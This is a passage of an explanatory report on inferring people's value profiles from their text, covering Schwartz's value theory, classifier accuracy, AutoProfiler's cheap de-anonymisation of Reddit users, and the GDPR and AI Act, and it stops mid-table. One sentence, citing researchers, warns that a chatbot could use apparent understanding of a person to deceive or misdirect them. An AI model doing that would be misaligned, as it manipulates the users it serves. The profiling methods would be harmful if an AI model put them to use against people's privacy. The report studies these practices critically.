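# Human review and user control of automated value profiles: how to check, correct and contest what a classifier says about a person

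## What a value profile is and how it comes to affect someone

A value profile is a record of what a person considers important, kept as scores or a written description. For decades, psychologists have made these profiles from questionnaires that people agreed to fill in. Software now produces them from things people wrote or clicked for some other purpose, such as chat messages, forum comments and job applications. An organisation can use the profile to adjust a service to the person, or to decide whether the person gets something they want.

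A hypothetical employer has 100,000 applicants. Each applicant writes answers to a few open questions, for instance about a mistake they made at work. A software tool scores each set of answers from 0 to 100 for how much the writer seems to value honesty, and flags everyone below 20. Flagged applicants get a rejection email, and no recruiter opens their file.

The tool is a classifier, which is software that uses data to assign a label or score to a person, text or event. The number from 0 to 100 is the score, and 20 is the threshold, the point below which the employer acts. "This applicant places little value on honesty" is an inference, a statement about a person that someone derived from data and the person never supplied. Once the employer saves the inference under the applicant's name, it becomes part of a profile, a stored set of labels, scores or descriptions used to predict or judge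 one person. It is a value profile because it concerns what the applicant holds important. If the tool flags someone who values honesty as much as anybody, that is a false flag, and the employer has to measure how often this happens.

### Schwartz's theory and the 57 questions

Most research on value profiles is based on the work of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz defines values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in someone's life. "Transsituational" means that a value applies across situations, unlike an opinion on a single issue such as rent control. Someone who values security, for example, cares about it in housing, work and family.

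*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) summarises the theory in three assumptions. First, values represent the goals people need to cope with three universal requirements: their biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of the group. Second, some of these goals fit together and others conflict, so values form a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Stimulation (novelty and excitement) is opposite security, because an action that serves one usually hinders the other. Third, the circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful. Schwartz first divided it into ten and later into 19.

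Honesty is not one of the ten values or the 19. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, lists "honest" among the words that express benevolence, along with helpful, forgiving, loyal and responsible. In the finer version, the nearest match is benevolence-dependability, which means being a reliable and trustworthy member of one's own group. That isn't quite what an employer has in mind, since someone who would lie to a customer to cover for a colleague could score high on it. So the tool in the example uses either a related value or its maker's own definition of honesty, and the decades of testing behind Schwartz's categories don't automatically apply to it.

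The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the 19 values with 57 items, three for each value. Most people finish it in four to eight minutes. Each item is one sentence about an imaginary person of the respondent's gender. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature", which measures universalism-nature. Respondents mark how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The questionnaire never uses the word "values". As Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) explain, many people have never put their values into words but can easily tell whether someone resembles them.

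Scoring takes two steps, which *AI and My Values (2026)*, a study of what language models can extract from casual conversation, sets out exactly. Researchers average the three answers for each value, then subtract the person's average across all 57 items:

centred score = mean of the value's three items − mean of all 57 items

The subtraction corrects for some people's habit of ticking high numbers for everything. Suppose an applicant answers 5, 5 and 4 on the dependability items, an average of 4.67, and averages 4.40 over the whole questionnaire. The centred score is +0.27, which means dependability matters to this person somewhat more than their values do on average.

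Whether +0.27 is a low score for dependability depends on the comparison. Schwartz and Cieciuch collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and dependability came second in the typical ranking, with a median group average of +0.73. The applicant's score is low compared with that figure, but above average compared with the applicant's other values. An employer who wants to flag people who "place little value on honesty" has to choose one of these comparisons, and they pick out different people. Schwartz and Cieciuch declined to publish norms because their tests did not support comparing average scores across cultures.

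The questionnaire is good by the standards of the field, but it measures some values less precisely than others. Cronbach's alpha, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently people answer the items for one value, averaged 0.70 across the 19 values, but it averaged 0.47 for humility.

### Reading values off text

If an employer gave job applicants the 57 items, they could easily guess which answer to a question about trustworthiness a recruiter would like, and they would have a reason to give it. Using text that people wrote about something else seems to avoid this problem. Such text is also quicker to gather in bulk. *Whose Values? (2025)* describes earlier work in which researchers ran a model over 11.4 million comments by 19,000 Reddit users and built a value profile of each user.

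Schwartz warned that it is "hazardous" to infer someone's priorities from their survey answers on specific issues, because several values can lie behind any one opinion. A person who names freedom of speech as the country's most important goal may be open-minded and tolerant, or may be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. The problem is worse with casual text, which nobody designed to tell such people apart. In *AI and My Values*, conversation about a visit to a rodeo was linked to the values of stimulation and tradition. That may be right, but someone could also go to a rodeo just because a friend had a spare ticket.

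*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such classifier, which starts with a small language model trained on arguments that human annotators had labelled with 20 values from Schwartz's system. The model processes a new text five times, listing the values it detects each time, and the software computes the share of runs in which each value appeared. Values whose share is above an upper threshold count as present, and those below a lower threshold are dropped. The values in between, on average 3.3 of the 20 in the main dataset, go to a larger model for a final answer. A finished label therefore already depends on thresholds within the classifier before any employer sets one.

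In Zhu and colleagues' scheme, 1 means that the text appeals to the value and 0 means that it has no clear connection to it. An applicant who wrote about learning to use a spreadsheet would therefore get a 0 for honesty, but this would not show that the applicant cares little about honesty. A 1 need not be praise either, because the small model is instructed to identify values that the text reflects *or opposes*. *Value Faces (2026)* handles missing evidence better. It had 12 language models rate the author of a chat from 1 to 5 on each of ten values, with a separate code, −1, for "no data". Two models rating the same conversation differed by an average of 0.84 points, though models that agree may share the same mistakes. If the invented employer's tool has no way to record "no evidence", it will treat applicants who never mentioned honesty as if they had spoken against it.

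### Profiles in plain words

A profile can also be written in prose. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use such profiles to try to predict how individual people, whom they call raters, would answer questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a comment is toxic.

The researchers randomly split a rater's past answers into two sets. They give the first set to a language model called the encoder and instruct it to list the values or beliefs the rater may have. The instruction includes the line "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive." The encoder produces a bulleted list with entries like "High tolerance for offensive language" or "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade". A second model, the decoder, receives this list and a question from the other set, and gives a probability for each possible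 answer. The decoder never receives the past answers, so the list is its only information about the rater. The researchers trained only the decoder, on half of the raters, and tested it on the other half. They left the encoder unchanged, partly so that its lists would stay readable and not become a code that only the two models could use.

To find out how much the list preserves, they compared decoders that had different information about the rater. For each one they measured the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the decoder gave to the rater's actual answer. Lower is better. The useful information in a profile is the drop in loss compared with a decoder that knows nothing about the rater, and the share kept is

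(loss with nothing − loss with profile) ÷ (loss with nothing − loss with past answers)

On OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions, the three losses were 0.987, 0.870 and 0.829. The second is 0.117 lower than the first, and the third is 0.158 lower than the first, which gives a ratio of 74%. Profiles written by the strongest encoder, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept more than 70% on all four large datasets.

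| Dataset | Correct with no information | Correct with written profile | Correct with past answers | Share of information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinions) | 52.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar (hate speech) | 70.5% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| DICES (toxicity in chatbot conversations) | 71.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 59.2% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

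The 70% is a share of the information that a person's past answers could offer, not of everything there is to know about the person. On OpinionQA, the profile raised the share of correct predictions by about eight percentage points, but roughly four in ten predictions were still wrong. The 94% for ValuePrism doesn't describe people, because the "raters" in that dataset are individual values, rights and duties. The choice of encoder also mattered a good deal. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller models made the predictions worse than using no profile.

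A written profile can also reveal information that its maker didn't ask for. Sorensen and colleagues grouped the OpinionQA raters by the profile that fitted them best. One group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the encoder had used only the raters' answers to a political opinion survey, without their stated ideology or party.

Sorensen and colleagues argue that prose profiles are worth using even though past answers predict better, because a person can read a description of themselves, see what the system assumes about them, and change it. Nobody can do that with a long row of numbers. They also tested whether a profile's wording affects the decoder's predictions in the way a reader would expect. They took two profiles that led to very different predictions on the same question and asked a language model to match each prediction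 to its profile. On whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, for example, one profile stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty. The model matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is decent evidence that the text steers the prediction in a way that makes intuitive sense. It is weaker evidence that people can inspect their profiles, because the judge was a language model and the researchers had picked the pairs with the largest differences. It is no evidence that the text is true of the person. Sorensen and colleagues call the profiles "guesses" and point out that several sets of values could explain the same answers, so the encoder may choose one arbitrarily. A clear sentence about someone can be wrong, and its clarity may make it more convincing, but a person can dispute it.

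### From answers to a rejection

In the hiring example, the route from an applicant's words to the rejection email has five stages, and different safeguards work at different ones.

| Stage | What happens in the example | Safeguards that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Applicants write their answers | Deciding whether the employer may make the profile at all |
| Inference | The classifier turns the answers into an honesty score | Measuring errors; telling applicants what the tool inferred |
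| Stored profile | The employer saves the score under the applicant's name | Letting applicants see and correct it |
| Threshold | The tool flags every score below 20 | Deciding which cases must wait for a person; human review |
| Consequence | The applicant gets a rejection email | Explaining the decision; hearing a challenge; repairing the harm |

Audits by outsiders cover the whole route.

The employer chooses the threshold, even though it looks like a technical setting, and small changes to it can affect many people. If 1% of 100,000 applicants score exactly 20, moving the cut-off from "below 20" to "below 21" rejects another 1,000 people, although nothing they wrote has changed.

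A correction can also come too late. If the employer emails a rejection in February and the applicant gets the stored score corrected in March, the rejection stands unless the employer reruns the later stages. The profile can also outlast the decision it was made for. The employer might consult the same honesty score two years later, when the applicant reapplies, or pass it to a sister company that never saw the original answers and can't tell how little evidence they contained.

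Someone can value honesty and still behave dishonestly. According to Schwartz, people act on trade-offs among several values at once, so even a perfectly accurate honesty score would not be enough to predict whether an applicant will file an honest expenses claim.

### When a wrong profile matters

Many uses of value profiles are minor. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles (2026)* uses questionnaire profiles of 959 Americans to work on adapting language models to individual users. If a chatbot wrongly infers that someone values tradition and adopts a formal tone, the user is mildly annoyed and can ask it to stop. A feed that puts the wrong articles first wastes a few minutes. Such mistakes do little harm, and the person can usually see them happening.

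A significant decision is one with legal or comparably serious effects, such as the loss of a job, credit, housing or income, though the exact legal test is not simple. A profile that does no harm when it sets a chatbot's tone can deprive someone of a job once an employer uses a threshold score to reject applicants, even if the software is identical. The rejected applicant sees only a polite email, with no sign that a score was involved. Safeguards therefore have to depend on how a profile is used, not just on the technique behind it.

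Two European Union (EU) laws come up most often in this report. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over it. The EU AI Act places duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, with stricter duties for riskier uses. The operator, meaning the organisation that uses a profile, is called a "controller" in the GDPR and a "deployer" in the AI Act. An employer in the EU that ran the honesty tool would be both.

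## Deciding whether the profile may be made at all

Before the employer in the hiring example buys the honesty tool, it has to decide whether it may score applicants at all. Under EU law, that depends mostly on why it wants the scores and whether it could get the same result less intrusively. Profiles that reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality face stricter rules, and the AI Act bans a few kinds of profiling.

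### Purpose and necessity

The GDPR allows organisations to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later uses incompatible with them. A purpose such as "to choose cashiers who will handle money without supervision" is specific enough for someone to ask whether an honesty score helps, while "to hire good people" is too vague. A specific purpose also makes a change of purpose easy to spot, for instance if the employer passes the scores to a sister company that sells insurance.

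The organisation also needs one of six legal grounds. All except consent cover only processing that is *necessary* for some purpose, such as performing a contract or pursuing a legitimate interest. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in a Lithuanian case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), shows how strict this requirement can be.

Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests. An ethics commission had to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. When the commission accused one head of failing to file a declaration, he replied that the publication was unlawful. The Court accepted that fighting corruption is a legitimate aim and that publication could help. It then asked whether the state could reasonably achieve the aim "just as effectively"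 in a way that intruded less on people's rights. The Lithuanian court that referred the case seemed to think so, since officials could check the declarations instead. The ethics commission objected that it didn't have enough staff to check them all. The Court answered that a public authority's lack of resources can never justify interfering with fundamental rights.

The judges also looked at individual items of data. The website could expose a conflict of interest by listing the interest under "spouse", without giving the spouse's name. Finally, they weighed the benefit against how serious the intrusion was, which depends on how sensitive the data are, how many people can see them, and how detailed a picture they give together.

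The Court was reviewing a national law, so a private employer may have more room to argue cost. But the Court read necessity together with data minimisation, a GDPR principle that also binds companies. Under this principle, an organisation may process only data that are adequate, relevant and no more than the purpose requires. An employer that wants to know about honesty therefore can't justify scoring all 19 of Schwartz's values just because the software offers them as a package.

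### Asking instead of inferring

Asking users directly is the obvious less intrusive option. A company that wants its chatbot to use the right tone can ask whether they prefer formal or casual replies, so it doesn't need to know how much they value tradition.

There are reasonable arguments for inferring values anyway. Few users of a news app will answer 57 questions about imaginary people, while software can adapt the app from what they already read. People also flatter themselves in self-reports. *AI and My Values* gives inference some support. Its 20 participants texted a chatbot for a month, then spent two hours examining what a language model had inferred from their messages. They praised it as a "third-person mirror", and 13 of them left convinced that AI can understand human values. The study also cites research suggesting that chatbot interviews reduce social desirability bias, the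 tendency to give answers that make one look good. However, this supports asking by chatbot rather than inferring, since people in an interview know they are being asked.

In the same study, however, the model's estimates agreed only moderately with the participants' questionnaire answers. It tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Participants complained that it gave too much weight to things they happened to mention and missed cultural nuance. The fact that they were convinced is weak evidence of accuracy, and it worried the researchers, who warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them.

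Another problem with the argument from flawed self-report is that the researchers measured their models against self-report. A study that scores a model by its agreement with a questionnaire can't show that the model is better than the questionnaire. To make that argument, an operator needs a third measure, such as what people later did.

For most personalised services, then, the operator can ask a short question and offer inference as an option that users switch on. Anyone who would rather not answer questions can choose to be profiled. Hiring is harder because applicants have a reason not to answer candidly, but the employer has other alternatives to profiling, such as checking references, setting a work trial, or watching new cashiers more closely during their probation.

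### Scores that reveal religion, politics or sexuality

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These include information about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, and anything that reveals their race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A company's ordinary business interests are not an exception.

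Some value profiles plainly fall under Article 9. One of the written profiles by Sorensen and colleagues includes the line "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade", which describes a political opinion. A numerical score with a neutral name is harder to classify, and the second half of C-184/20 is relevant to it. The Lithuanian declarations in that case didn't mention anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could often work it out from the name of a partner.

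The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that publishing data liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing special category data. Its legal adviser, the Advocate General, had noted that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs but data "concerning" sexual orientation. "Revealing" fits facts that a reader has to deduce, while "concerning" seems to call for a more direct link. The Court declined to treat the two kinds of data differently, because the GDPR itself defines data "concerning" health as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and because a narrow reading would weaken the extra protection that Article 9 is meant to give.

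This reasoning might cover a score for "tradition", because Schwartz's definition of that value includes religious customs as well as family and cultural ones. Religious belief is also in the "revealing" group, where even the narrower reading allows for deduction. But a tradition score is weaker evidence of religion than a husband's name is of a man's sexual orientation. A high score could belong to a devout Catholic or to an atheist who cooks his grandmother's recipes every Christmas. The court didn't specify how reliable the deduction has to be. If any statistical link were enough, first names and postcodes would be special category data too, and few organisations could function.

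Whether Article 9 covers the score probably depends on how the operator makes and keeps it. If the software raises the tradition score whenever someone mentions church, or stores it beside the comments that produced it, there is a strong case that Article 9 applies. The case is more doubtful for a bare number. But the Court chose the wider reading, so a careful operator would treat the score as protected until it has evidence otherwise. It can get that evidence by asking volunteers about their religion and testing how well the score predicts their answers.

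An honesty score probably reveals nothing on the Article 9 list, but the text it is based on might. An applicant who describes miscounting donations at their mosque has told the employer their religion, whatever the score.

### How much ordinary comments reveal

People also reveal a great deal in comments on unrelated subjects. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system built to test how much a stranger could learn about people who post under pseudonyms. The researchers ran it on 250 very active Reddit users, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments.

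AutoProfiler uses four agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. One plans the next step, one fetches the user's posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details, and one removes duplicates and contradictions. Nobody tells the system which details to look for. In one example, it infers something about a user's height because he wonders whether he would fit into a Mazda Miata, a small sports car. The system rates its confidence in each detail from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only those rated 4 or 5, which was more than 98% of them.

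This left an average of 86 attributes per user. The researchers classed 56.2% of the attributes as sensitive and the other 43.8% as information that could help identify the person. Their "sensitive" category includes family matters and personal experiences as well as health, so the figure doesn't mean that 56.2% of the attributes fall under Article 9. AutoProfiler also wasn't measuring values.

Two of the researchers checked accuracy by independently judging a random sample of 1,000 attributes, and counted an attribute as correct only if both agreed. Every attribute rated 4 or 5 passed. But the researchers didn't know who the Reddit users were, so they could judge only whether an attribute followed from the comments, not whether it was true.

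A separate test on 220 Twitter users came closer to checking whether the profiles were true. The researchers masked names, places and events in the tweets, then compared the inferred attributes with what was publicly known about the users. They checked academics and PhD students against homepages and professional profiles. For celebrities, they relied on GPT-4's knowledge of the person, which is a weaker check. Between 82% and 91% of the attributes were correct, depending on the language model and the group of users. If the Reddit profiles had the same error rate, a typical one would contain roughly 8 to 15 false statements.

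True statements that an operator had no reason to collect are a problem for it, as are false ones. A system that looks for anything it can find is hard to reconcile with data minimisation, and so is the instruction Sorensen and colleagues gave their encoder to be as exhaustive as possible, even if that meant speculating. That instruction is reasonable in an experiment, but an employer with a stated purpose would have to limit the tool to that purpose.

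Cost is no longer a barrier to profiling. AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and $0.59 to profile a Twitter user, while a human took roughly an hour. At that price, the employer could profile all 100,000 applicants for $59,000, if it could find their accounts. Pseudonyms offer only partial protection. Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn for the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles. They narrowed each to fewer than five candidates and singled out one person using only location, occupation, education and gender.

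### What the AI Act bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices regardless of any safeguards. The European Commission gives the most detailed interpretation of these bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission calls them non-binding and leaves the final interpretation to the Court of Justice. Three of the bans directly affect value profiles, and two of those concern biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or movements, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm.

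| Practice | What the AI Act bans | What the ban leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people over a period of time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context | Lawful ratings for a specific purpose, with relevant data and proportionate consequences, such as credit scores that use income and expenses |
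| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data at work or in education | Medical and safety uses; reading customers' emotions; analysing the tone of written text |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired datasets; sorting people by eye colour; inferring beliefs from text |

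The right-hand column describes only the limits of Article 5. A company that infers religion from essays doesn't break the ban on biometric categorisation, but it still has to satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR.

The social scoring ban is the one most likely to apply to a value profile made from text, because it covers "inferred" personality characteristics and binds private companies as well as governments. The European Commission gives the example of an insurer that uses unrelated spending data from a bank to set life insurance premiums. Adding human review doesn't necessarily avoid the ban, which still applies if the AI score plays a sufficiently important role. But the words "over a certain period of time" suggest that the ban doesn't cover a single rating from one specific context. The honesty tool is therefore probably not social scoring, since it scores a few answers that applicants wrote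 for this job. If the employer ran AutoProfiler on years of applicants' Reddit comments and rejected people because of the results, every condition of the ban could be met.

The ban has been tested very little so far. No authority had announced any action under it when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, wrote *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The ban on emotion recognition protects job candidates as well as employees. It covers only biometric data, so an employer may analyse the wording of an applicant's answer but may not use typing rhythm to detect nervousness. A tool that analysed video interviews for signs of an intention to deceive would probably be banned, because the Commission interprets "emotions" to include intentions.

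A fourth ban, which matters particularly for honesty scores, is the AI Act's ban on systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The Commission thinks this generally doesn't apply to private companies protecting their own interests in the ordinary course of business, as long as any link to crime is incidental. That is harder to argue when a vendor advertises its honesty score as a way to spot future thieves.

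### Whether the employer may use the honesty tool

The tool as described so far probably passes Article 5 but fails the ordinary test of necessity. The employer's purpose is legitimate, at least for jobs that involve money or confidential information. But the employer would need evidence that low scorers behave less honestly at work, and a score for how much someone *values* honesty doesn't provide that. Without such evidence, the tool isn't suitable for its purpose, so it fails the test before alternatives need to be considered.

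An employer that can't read 100,000 applications has a fair reason to screen applicants somehow, but not to screen them for honesty, even if the vendor has good evidence. It could filter by qualifications or a short work sample, then assess honesty through references and interviews with the few who remain. Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem either, because applicants who think they'll lose the job if they refuse aren't choosing freely.

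A narrower version would have a better chance. The employer could use the tool only for cashiers, ask only about situations at work, switch off every score except honesty, and delete the scores once it has filled the posts. It would probably also have to set out its reasoning in an impact assessment before starting. A company hiring through a gig platform would have to check the limits on data use in the Platform Work Directive. Even then, the case for using the tool would depend on the vendor's evidence that the score predicts conduct in that job.

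## Measuring how often the profile is wrong

The vendor's claim that the honesty tool is 95% accurate means little until the vendor says what it compared the scores with. There is no direct record of how much an applicant values honesty, so a tester has to use a stand-in, such as what other people conclude from the same text, the applicant's answers to a questionnaire, the applicant's own opinion of the profile, or the applicant's later behavior. A profile can match one of these well and another badly.

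### Other readers

The cheapest way to measure the software's errors is to compare its labels with those of other readers. A company pays people to label some texts, treats the majority label as correct, and counts how often the software matches it. But *Whose Values?* gives good reason to doubt that a correct label always exists. In that study, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from the social network X, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. When two people rated the same post, the rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.201, where 1 means they put the values in the same order and around 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

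One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Its raters all thought it strongly expressed concern for equality and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging other people and others saw little humility in it, and both readings were valid.

The figure of 0.201 makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. Most posts express few values, so most scores are 0, and two raters who each mark a single, different value get a correlation of about −0.05 despite agreeing on the other 17. Carelessness probably isn't the main explanation for the disagreement, because the raters were trained and had to pass a short test, though an easy one. Some of the disagreement was also systematic, since for eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how much raters held the value themselves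 helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

Without further training, GPT-4o agreed with individual raters less (0.165) than they agreed with each other. Training it on the posts that people agreed about most raised its agreement to 0.294, and adding each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334. The model became better at predicting what a particular reader will see in a post, but these scores don't measure whether the post's author holds the value. A tool for judging honesty, tuned in the same way to an employer's recruiters, would reproduce the recruiters' impressions, whether right or wrong.

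Raters disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability. A typical rater's scores for these values differed from the other raters' average by 1.5 to 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 points for personal security. Dependability is the closest of the 19 values to honesty, so a vendor that trained its classifier on human labels should report how often the labellers agreed with each other before reporting how often the classifier agreed with them.

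### A month of chats against a questionnaire

A questionnaire at least involves the person the profile describes. *AI and My Values* compared AI-generated profiles with questionnaire answers for 20 participants, using a method called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). The participants were in their twenties, had varied cultural backgrounds, and came from the researchers' own networks. They sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days to a chatbot named Day, which posed as a friend and was not instructed to ask about values. They also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each person's chats and answered the same 57 items as if it were that person.

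The model exactly matched the participant's answer 30.1% of the time and was within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses would be within one point 33% to 50% of the time, depending on the participant's answer. Random guesses would match exactly 17% of the time. Always guessing a typical answer would do better than random guessing.

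The researchers therefore also calculated a weighted kappa for each value. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, given how often the person and the model use each number, and 1 when agreement is perfect. The weighting makes large misses count more than small ones.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
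| Benevolence-dependability | 38.1% | 79.4% | 0.24 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction-thought (forming one's own ideas) | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Three quarters of the model's scores for self-direction-thought came within one point, but the model still did no better than chance. Probably almost everyone in this young, educated group valued independent thinking, so giving everybody a high score would usually be close without distinguishing between people. An employer that wants to pick out particular applicants needs the comparison with chance in the last column, though a vendor would rather advertise the within-one-point rate in the column before it.

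The researchers think the model's bias towards self-direction and away from tradition probably came from its training data. Collecting more messages might not fix it, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The researchers recommend regularly checking each value against people's own reports and adjusting for the difference. They also suspect their group included too few people with traditional values, whom this bias would misdescribe most.

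Some errors came from reading too much into small details. The model scored one participant 2 out of 6 on the importance of being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, but his own answer was 5. Other errors came from treating a lack of evidence as a sign of low importance. The model gave another participant a 2 for wanting his country to be secure and stable because the subject had never come up, but his own answer was also 5. The honesty tool would make the same mistake if it had no way to record "no evidence".

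However, the questionnaire was sometimes the less reliable of the two. One participant realised she had misread several items, and another thought Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle. Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency, was only 0.48 for dependability in this group and 0.18 for self-direction-thought. No model can agree well with all three of a person's answers if those answers barely agree with each other.

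### Why a convinced user is weak evidence

The participants also compared pairs of charts, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented their values better. In two rounds, one chart was a deliberate inversion of the other. In the last round, one chart came from their questionnaire and the AI made the other from their chats. Fifteen chose the questionnaire chart and five chose the AI's. With only 20 people, the real share preferring the questionnaire chart could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten.

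Yet most participants ended up convinced that AI can understand human values, probably in part because, after choosing, they could read the model's reasoning for every item. The model wrote this reasoning in the first person and, for some participants, in their own language. The man whom the model gave a 2 for national security had given it a 5 himself, but he agreed when he read that it was "not really something I think about". The model had based this plausible account on a gap in his chats, and it made him start to doubt his own answer.

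Another part of the study shows that a description can seem half right to people even when it isn't based on them. Participants rated AI-written answers to personal questions, such as what love means to them, on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 6. Answers based on their own chats averaged 4.83, answers written to be their opposite averaged 2.27, and answers based on random values averaged 3.70, slightly above the midpoint. Some participants gave the random answers middling scores because the answers were pleasant and general. An operator that asks users whether their profile "sounds like them" should therefore include some random profiles for comparison, because a score of 3.70 could mean that the real profiles contain nothing about the user.

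The researchers separate perceived from actual alignment and treat what participants said as evidence only of perceived alignment. The person's own judgement is still worth having, since nobody else could have said that the kebab had nothing to do with wealth. But the operator should ask for that judgement before showing the person the inference and the reasons for it.

### The same answer every time

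Vendors may also point out that their tool gives the same score whenever it reads the same text. This consistency is necessary for accuracy but is only weak evidence of it. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The interviewees also completed a ten-item test of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These are traits, not values, but the software's task is similar.

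A model can score people consistently but inaccurately. The researchers ran one language model three times on the same interviews, and its scores for conscientiousness were identical each time. But the best correlation that any of their models achieved with people's own conscientiousness scores was 0.25, which means that the best model's scores accounted for about 6% of the differences between people.

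These were fairly small models from 2025, and a ten-item personality test is crude. Larger models have done somewhat better. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Peters and Matz found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read Facebook posts, and that Piastra and Catellani found roughly 0.25 to 0.40 with ChatGPT-4. In the latter study, the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. *AI and My Values* describes a similar case, in which the model gave one participant a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, with 95% confidence, though she had given herself a 3.

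Tools have more trouble staying consistent when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. One experiment used a simple classifier to read the internal estimates that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, made of who was writing. It compared 520 pairs of messages that differed in a single feature, such as an emoji. Adding one emoji changed the estimated gender in 15% of the relevant pairs, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the writer's estimated education, and typos tended to lower it. Switching from American to British spelling made almost no difference.

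That experiment tested demographic guesses, not values, and the model labeled nearly everyone male to begin with. But the employer can easily use the same method: have 500 old answers rewritten with simpler grammar and the same content, score them again, and count how many cross the threshold of 20. If many do, the tool is partly scoring how people write.

### Predicting what people choose

What the employer really wants to know is what an applicant will do, which even an accurate value profile may not predict.

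Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour, with follow-up questions adapted to their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, each a choice between competing values or obligations. GPT-5 predicted each participant's answers from the interview transcript. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-5 predict the answers with no information about the person, and they also tested guessing the answer that most of the other participants chose.

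| Basis for the prediction | Average accuracy on the 25 dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the others | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation made no reliable difference, and the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

To find out why, Su and colleagues had another language model audit 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that would have distinguished the person's actual choice from the alternatives. If the information isn't there, a newer model can't extract it either. The same interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's Myers-Briggs personality types. The researchers conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not how someone decides when values conflict.

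The study is small, and choosing an option in a dilemma isn't the same as acting. It may also be easier to predict whether someone will steal from a till than how they will answer a question with no right answer. But the honesty tool uses only a few written answers, which contain much less information than an hour's interview.

### Claims with no evidence behind them

A written profile may contain dozens of statements, and each should also be checked for support in what the person said. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) did this for 12 language models in *The Personalization Mirage*. They created 150 fictional people and told the models three facts about each, such as that the person was a software engineer, had been rock climbing, and had a cat that knocked over their coffee. The models then did six tasks for each person, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's home. Another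 model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out every claim about the person, 143,616 in total, and sorted each into one of four groups.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
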